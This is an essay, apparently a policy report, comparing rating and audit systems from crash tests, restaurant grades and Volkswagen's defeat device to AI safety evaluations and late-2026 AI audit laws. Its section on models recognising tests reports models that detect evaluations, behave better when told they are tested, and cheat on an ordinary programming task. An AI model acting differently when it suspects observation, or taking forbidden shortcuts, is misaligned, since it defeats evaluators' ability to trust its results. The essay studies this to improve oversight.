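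Manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass and that no car could ever earn four stars, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars in its round to earn four, according to Euro NCAP (1997). In 2001, the Renault Laguna got five stars under a revised scale, helped by better head protection and seatbelts, and other manufacturers began competing for the same result. By 2017, nine out of ten cars sold in Europe had a rating, according to Autocar Pro's *Crash testing helps save 78,000 lives over past 20 years in Europe*.

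The stars seem to have reflected real differences in safety. The European Commission cites research finding that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. It is harder to say how much the ratings improved car safety, because the European Union also made crash tests compulsory for new models from 1998.

Progress was slower for people outside the car. In the first tests, no vehicle scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, and Euro NCAP at first published pedestrian protection as a separate score that buyers could ignore. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars had to protect pedestrians too.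 An AI rating could similarly include the risk of biological weapons in the one grade that customers look at.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County tried a similar idea with restaurants. Its inspectors already scored kitchens out of 100, but few diners saw the results. In January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens, the county introduced letter-grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

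Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, and some left it voluntary, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants under different rules. Inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was compulsory and by slightly less where it was voluntary. Voluntary display may have worked because diners assumed the worst about restaurants that displayed nothing, as buyers do in Lizzeri's model of certification.

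Revenue rose about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell about 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with sales of $1 million a year, an A was therefore worth about $50,000 more in sales than a B. A kitchen scoring 88 had a strong reason to improve, but one scoring 91 had much less reason to aim for 99.

Higher scores could also mean that inspectors were grading more generously, especially for restaurants just below 90. Jin and Leslie's best evidence that kitchens had become cleaner was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, compared with the rest of California.

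That finding has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak passed. They found the same apparent benefit in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

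Their criticism doesn't affect the revenue figures, so diners probably did respond to the cards. But without evidence that illness fell, it is hard to tell whether higher grades reflected cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Ho had already found in a 2012 study that nearly every restaurant in San Diego, which had a much older grading system, got an A.

### Safer on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front, as it might clip a tree. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened them.

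In 2016 IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had a "good" rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well.

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the RAV4, the crash crushed the cabin 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the passenger door opened. The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on their two sides. The other five looked symmetrical, but four of them protected the passenger less well than the driver, so a buyer could not have spotted the problem by looking.

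Nobody had cheated, since every car has a driver, many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. The rating had made drivers safer, but it was a much weaker measure of the whole car's safety than a customer might have thought.

### Cleaner in the laboratory

Volkswagen cheated by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned on the full pollution controls only during tests, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exposed it in September 2015.

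The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess emissions, because Volkswagen's software kept them within the limit during those tests.

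Manufacturers can also legally tailor a car to its test. European taxes and emissions rules relied on a laboratory measurement of carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on how much fuel a car burns. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared official fuel consumption figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought. Actual consumption exceeded the official figures by roughly 10% in the early 2000s and by around 50% for models introduced by 2014.

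Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that buyers gained on balance, even if the official figures fooled them. It cost manufacturers less to exploit the test than to build a more efficient engine, and they passed much of the saving on through lower prices. The extra carbon dioxide harmed everyone else. Customers therefore may not always object to a misleading test, even after they learn about it.

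### How the testers responded

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and soon made it a condition of its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. A new test can fix a known gap quickly, but only after someone thinks to create the test.

Unpredictable tests can protect against gaps in testing that nobody has thought of. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. Suppose IIHS had tossed a coin to choose which side of each car to crash, after the design was final. If strengthening the passenger side cost $5 million and a poor rating cost $20 million in lost sales, a manufacturer that skipped the work would have saved $5 million but faced an expected loss of $10 million. Strengthening both sides would have been the more profitable choice, even though IIHS still crashed only one.

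Since 2017, Europe has also required new models to pass an emissions test on the road. Since 2021, new cars have carried meters that record how much fuel they use, which lets regulators measure the gap between laboratory and road results. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 still emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the newer laboratory test. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times the official figure, largely because drivers charged them less than the test assumed.

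### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the nearest thing in AI safety to Euro NCAP's star ratings. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

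Companies show some signs of responding to the grades. Meta published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. Five companies published or updated frameworks, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, which could explain the changes at least as well as the grades do.

But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They did this while an outside panel was grading them. The top grade was still a C+, unchanged from the December 2025 grade reported in a Los Angeles Times article on Magzter.

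One reason for the weak response may be that few customers choose an AI system by its developer's grade. A family comparing two cars could see at once which one protected them better, but the Index grades a company's overall conduct. A business that wants help with its accounts gains little from a supplier with a better policy on existential risk.

The Index is also easier to satisfy with documents than a crash test is, because its reviewers mostly judge what companies disclose, whereas Euro NCAP's engineers crash the car. The Institute lists ways for each company to raise its grade with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Those would be real improvements for companies that have neither, but a company could follow the advice and earn a better grade without changing how it tests its models.

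### Choosing what to submit

Developers respond much more strongly to rankings of ability. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. By 2025, developers routinely cited high LMArena rankings when announcing new models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart, with several other models ranked between them.

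A developer can gain a lot from luck of this kind. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A bond issuer that publishes the best of several credit ratings benefits in the same way, but has far fewer ratings to choose from.

Having new voters score the winning version again removes the effect of luck, but a version built to please voters would still keep its lead. The harm then comes when people mistake that version for the released product. In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena. The publicly downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

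LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its rules. It disputed several of Singh and colleagues' claims and continued to allow private testing before release, which it defended as useful to developers. Later in 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI companies, so some of the companies it ranks are now its customers.

Safety testers face a simpler form of selection, because developers can choose not to submit a model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without sending it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR did test the model, so this doesn't mean Anthropic had something to hide. But while a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer if the manufacturer doesn't supply one, AISI has no similar way to get a model that its developer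 offers only to selected partners.

### When the model may recognize the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look different from real work. For example, the instructions may be unusually tidy, or a password may be in an obvious place.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the real test as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

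Suppose a model classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, and behaves well only when it classifies a task as a test. It will behave well in 90% of tests but only 10% of real tasks.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026, summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网). AISI therefore can't assume that the model believed the situation was real. The other 4% of episodes aren't a clean comparison either, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

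But a model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it wonders about tests during real tasks. If it did so in only 5% of them, the thought would be about 19 times as common in tests, but at 90% it would be almost equally common in both.

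The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of an ability test, such as whether the model can keep to a word count, from suspicion of a safety test. A single percentage covering both can rise while suspicion of safety tests stays the same.

How far AISI's result undermines a test also depends on what the test measures. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, whether or not it thought the network was real, but a model that fails may have held back. The result undermines tests of good behavior most, because a model could behave well just for the test. Li and colleagues point out that it could also behave worse than usual if it decides that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

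Experiments have found effects in both directions. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of what the test measured pushed the model's results in the opposite direction from a true one.

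*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, like Volkswagen's cars, behaved better when it was told it was being tested. On a task that tempted it to cheat, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The experiment used a single task, and peralice called the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also did best where testers usually look, as the SUVs did. It seemed almost perfectly honest on most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

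Developers could directly measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a customer can't tell whether to trust the audit more or less.

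The AI equivalent of a road test is observing the model in real use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a compromise that OpenAI has tried. Before releasing a new model, researchers have it continue real conversations with an older one. A study of GPT-5.4 examined kinds of misbehavior that later became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. The replayed conversations also looked much more like real use to the model. Tasks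 that involve files and websites are harder to replay because researchers have to simulate those too.

Replaying conversations will usually miss dangers that rarely come up. If one conversation in 10 million involves a serious attempt to make a virus, a sample of 100,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none. Evaluators still have to invent tests for such dangers, and these invented tests are the ones a model is most likely to recognize.

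Evaluators can at least report when a model's recognition of a test has spoiled the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A public rating could include a grade of "unable to rate" for such cases, provided developers couldn't advertise it as a pass.

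## What legal requirements do to competition between standards

A law that requires audits creates immediate demand for auditors, because developers can't opt out as they can with a public rating. Whether developers look for a good audit or a cheap one depends on how much of the audit the law specifies.

### A law that requires only an audit

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to have an independent audit each year but doesn't specify what the audit must include. One auditor offers 600 hours of work for $300,000, another offers 200 hours for $100,000, and either report satisfies the law. A developer that wants to find its own faults may still pay for the longer audit, but one that only wants to comply will buy the shorter one. The law therefore creates demand for the cheapest standard that satisfies it, and a third auditor can win clients by offering a 50-hour audit for even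 less.

A legal requirement for outside audits may also make careful developers harder to recognize. Paying for any audit sets a developer apart when most have none, but not when the law requires everyone to have one, and few customers will ask how many hours each audit took.

Suppose the law also specifies what auditors must test, what access they get and how many attempts they make, and that this work takes 600 hours. Auditors can still compete on price, but only by doing the same work more efficiently, for example by automating part of it. They can also compete on quality by doing more than the law requires.

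Lawmakers can set rules for auditors as well as for audits. A licensing rule can keep out the firm with the 50-hour audit. Barring companies from choosing their own auditors can stop them from shopping for lenient ones, as random assignment probably helped to do in Gujarat. These rules work best together, because a licensed auditor can still run an easy test if the law allows it, and a company that chooses its own auditor can still look for the licensed one that scores a hard test most generously.

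AI tests written into law can become outdated before legislators replace them, because models can master a new test within months and amending a statute often takes years. Lawmakers can avoid this by naming a body to write and update the standard, as the United States did for company audits after Enron collapsed.

### Company audits before and after Enron

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants audit their accounts. For decades, the law let accountants decide most of what an audit had to involve. Their professional association, the AICPA, wrote the auditing standards, and accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Managers often had the main say in choosing the auditor, which could also sell consulting to the company.

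In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work for Enron. Enron had been hiding debts in partnerships that it controlled, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Weeks later, the accounting firm announced that a rival, Deloitte, had reviewed Andersen's quality controls under the profession's review system and found them satisfactory.

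Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of public companies, registers the firms that may carry them out, and can fine or expel those firms. It inspects the largest firms' work every year and that of most others at least every three years. The companies whose accounts need auditing fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so none of them can threaten to stop paying.

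The Act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the reform is mainly a test of what a written standard and regular inspections can do under that arrangement.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in a 2011 study that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, they had done worse work than the auditors that stayed. After changing auditors, their former clients were also more likely to receive a warning that the company might not survive, which a lenient auditor would be reluctant to give.

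Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. All the auditors had to follow the same written standards, but those the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differ in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

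Some audits fall short even with a legal minimum. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. (They deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.) In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred BF Borgers, a PCAOB-registered firm, from practicing before it because of failures in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. Auditors, like carmakers, can also prepare for a test they know about in advance. The accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after some of its staff used leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and went back over the paperwork for them.

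Licensing AI auditors would run into a shortage that accounting didn't face. The American market could lose 600 weak accounting firms and still have plenty left, but only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model closely. A strict licensing rule introduced too soon might leave developers with one or two auditors to choose from, or none.

### When strict rules spread

A strict rule can raise standards outside the place that passed it. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California limited car pollution before the federal government did, and in 1970 Congress let it keep setting its own limits. Other states later gained the right to adopt California's limits, and national limits moved toward them.

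Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in California, where the law requires cleaner exhaust that costs $100 per car. Fitting it to the cars sold elsewhere would cost $90 million a year. If making two versions would add more than that to its costs, the carmaker will sell the clean version everywhere. Otherwise, it will keep selling the dirtier version in other states.

In Vogel's account, strict rules spread only when voters in a large, rich market want them and some companies gain from their spread. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in the United States, so they supported stricter emission limits in Europe, where the change would cost some of their rivals more. The effect is weaker for rules about how a factory operates, because a foreign product made under worse conditions can look the same when it arrives.

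Anu Bradford, a law professor, describes a similar "Brussels effect" in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide. She lists five conditions for it. The market must be too large to abandon, and the regulator must have the skill and power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, treating Europe separately must be impractical or too expensive for the company.

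That last condition often fails. In 2018, shortly before Europe's new privacy law took effect, Facebook stopped applying its Irish subsidiary's terms to about 1.5 billion users outside Europe, so that the law would not cover them. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, withheld some of its AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation.

AI evaluations should spread more easily than catalytic converters, because a developer pays for a test once per model instead of once per copy. If Europe requires a $5 million evaluation, using the results in Texas costs almost nothing extra. The consequences of the test are easier to confine to Europe, since a developer whose model fails there could still sell it in Texas. People in Texas could at least read about the failure if the law required the developer to publish it.

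Weak rules can spread as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state laws and international rules and finds four recurring measures, including a written safety framework, public disclosure of it and an assessment of the model's risks. The rules are converging mostly on paperwork, which a developer can write once and adapt for every government that asks.

### Private regulators that compete

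In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed combining a legal minimum with competition. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators and follow its rules.

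Each private regulator would design its own methods, such as testing before release or monitoring afterward. Companies could switch between regulators, so a regulator that achieved the required outcome at lower cost would win clients. The government would check the results and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients fell short, so a lenient regulator could not prosper for long, provided the government could detect those failures.

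That condition is easier to meet for car accidents, which happen every day, than for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the first regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the second would have a 90% chance. The government could almost never tell them apart by their results, so it would have to test the regulators directly, for instance by planting faults for them to find.

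The government must also be willing to withdraw a private regulator's license. If one regulator oversaw four of the six largest developers, withdrawing its license would leave most of the industry without oversight, and both the government and the regulator would know that.

In *Both eyes open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han study how a government should pay auditors in such a market. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually copy the most successful strategies. Companies can gain by cutting corners on safety. Auditors can invest in better tools or save the money, and the government can't directly see which they chose. Companies may learn how good their auditor is, and behave safely only when it is good enough to catch them.

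Bova and colleagues warn that paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behavior can destroy the market for good auditing. Once an auditor has good tools, its clients behave safely, so it catches nothing and earns no reward. It then stops investing in its tools, and the clients start behaving unsafely again. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government instead pay auditors unless it finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

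The table shows the difference with invented numbers. Good tools cost an auditor $2 million a year. The first scheme pays the auditor only for dangers it catches. The second pays $5 million a year, which the auditor loses if the government discovers a danger the auditor missed. The government discovers 60% of missed dangers.

| | Auditor buys good tools, so the company behaves safely | Auditor has poor tools, so the company cuts corners |
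|---|---|---|
| Payment only for catches | −$2 million | $0 |
| Regular payment, lost after a missed danger | $3 million | $2 million |

The second scheme works here because the auditor earns $1 million more by investing. If the government discovered only 30% of missed dangers, an auditor with poor tools would expect to keep $3.5 million and would no longer earn more by investing. The scheme therefore works well for common faults, but for a danger that rarely materializes, the government again needs a way to check the auditor's work before anything goes wrong.

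### The rules at the end of 2026

Companies have so far made voluntary promises, while legislators have passed disclosure laws and introduced bills. The three bills in the table are not law.

| Rule | Who is examined | Who picks the examiner | Against what standard | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | The company | The company's own controls | No stated penalty |
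| California's SB 53 (in force) | No compulsory audit; large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | The company | Its own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No compulsory audit | The company, if it hires one | Its own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million, and more for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, every year | The company, but the auditor must be independent | Legal duties that center on the company's own framework | Civil penalties |
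| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply with a binding law) | Signatories with the most capable models | The company, from qualified outside evaluators | The company's framework and the Code's requirements for testing | Under the law, fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | A new federal regulator would set up the evaluation system | No binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
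| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | The federal regulator | Federal requirements for approval | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of advanced models | Government places its own evaluators inside companies | Federal evaluations | Government could block a model; developers liable for harm to outsiders |

#### The accord

The White House accord is close to an audit requirement that doesn't specify what the audit must cover. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside "auditor or evaluator" that also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.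 Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies did not set deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post reports that each agreed to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. They could hire auditors a month before finishing the standards that the auditors will check. Stan points out that there is no deadline for completing the audits. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract for a two-week review of documents.

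The board committee resembles the committees that hire accountants under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it may meet too late to hire the auditor. Each company will only "aim to" have its committee meet by January 31, when the auditor should already be in place.

The accord could still become stricter. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says the measures may eventually become law. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force overseeing AI policy has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity risks, biosecurity risks and the problem of keeping models under control. The task force has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It could use that time to specify what an audit must include, which would matter more than the hiring deadline.

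#### The states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies know the most about their models, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Public bodies can check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

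This approach avoids locking in a bad test, but it can penalize developers for making specific promises. Suppose one developer's framework promises 100 attempts at every hacking task and another's promises "appropriate testing". If both make 50 attempts, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A lawyer protecting that company would advise it to promise less next year. Singer and colleagues say California has to decide early how detailed frameworks must be, and that choice may affect rigor more than any of the others they list. If the state required every framework to give the number of attempts and the token cap, developers could no longer protect themselves by leaving those numbers out.

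The penalties also look small beside the cost of an audit. A developer with a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would expect to lose $100,000, about a tenth of the price of the cheapest AAL-2 audit, though bad publicity could cost it much more. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the law might be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues support the law but agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. One of them works for the evaluator Transluce and another has since joined Anthropic, and both organizations have a stake in how that system develops.

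SB 53 has already spread in the way Vogel described. Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after an agreement that brought it closer to California's law, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of a whole company is hard to confine to one state, so the Illinois audit could become the national default. That would be good if Illinois required demanding audits. But if the audits mainly check whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself, the cheapest audit that satisfies the law could spread just as far, and developers could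 cite it when customers ask for a better one.

#### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is separate from the delayed standards for high-risk systems that the European committee JTC 21 is writing.

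That chapter specifies more of what an evaluation must include than any American law does. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art methods, try hard to draw out a model's abilities, and give evaluators enough access and time. They also generally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion a year.

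The developer still picks the evaluator, and the duty to use one has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. Like any comparison with the previous model, this could let small increases in risk add up. The second applies when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offered poor access might get no applicants and then use the exception. The Commission would need to examine the terms the developer offered as well as its search.

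#### Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft and reached the House as a bill within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The July version had sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praised the bill in terms similar to Hadfield and Clark's, calling in a statement on Capitol Releases for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

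The July version would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits of frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Replacing several state audits with one federal audit would save developers money, and it would not reduce protection if the federal audit were strict. But a federal law that overrode state audits without setting strict standards of its own would make standards converge by removing the stricter ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, with compulsory independent audits and government-written safety standards.

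By December the proposals had moved in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

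The bills differ most in how much they leave to the market. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, so private evaluators could still compete by requiring less of developers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would stop developers from choosing the easiest certifier, but the whole industry would then depend on one regulator's tests, and a weakness in them would affect every model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended harm to outsiders. The liability rule would give developers a reason to exceed the government's test, because passing it would not necessarily protect them from the cost of an accident. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in an industry where models improve every few months.

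### Government institutes without legal power

Governments can also shape standards by publishing methods and offering to test models, without requiring anything. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading example. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, it warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI plans to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

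Voluntary guidance can gain legal force in other countries. SB 53 requires developers to explain how their frameworks take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If developers accepted AISI's methods as best practice, a California company would have to address them, even though neither California nor Britain had passed a law about them. Europe's requirement for state-of-the-art testing could have a similar effect.

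Institutes have begun to agree on methods. In July 2026 a network with members in ten places, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first joint guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A lawmaker with no technical staff could adopt guidance like this as a requirement for developers instead of inventing a test. The guidance would have to be specific, because a developer could meet a recommendation of "adequate" effort by doing almost anything.

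In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that AISI's Inspect software could become the industry standard. They also want AISI to help write requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical services such as power and water. Britain's national accreditation body would certify firms that meet these requirements, and government departments would buy from the certified firms. This would use the state's purchasing power to set a minimum standard for evaluators, and it could work without a law that covers every developer.

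AISI's influence over frontier models is less secure because it depends on companies' goodwill. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI went 17 days without access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. AISI may therefore hesitate to publish a standard that developers dislike.

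The American government has more leverage, but outsiders know less about how it tests models. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration then finished a voluntary framework for deciding how to handle new models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

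It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on what access evaluators get, how much effort they put in and what counts as a pass. If the government published these rules, customers and insurers could require the same terms in their contracts, and other evaluators could try to improve on them.
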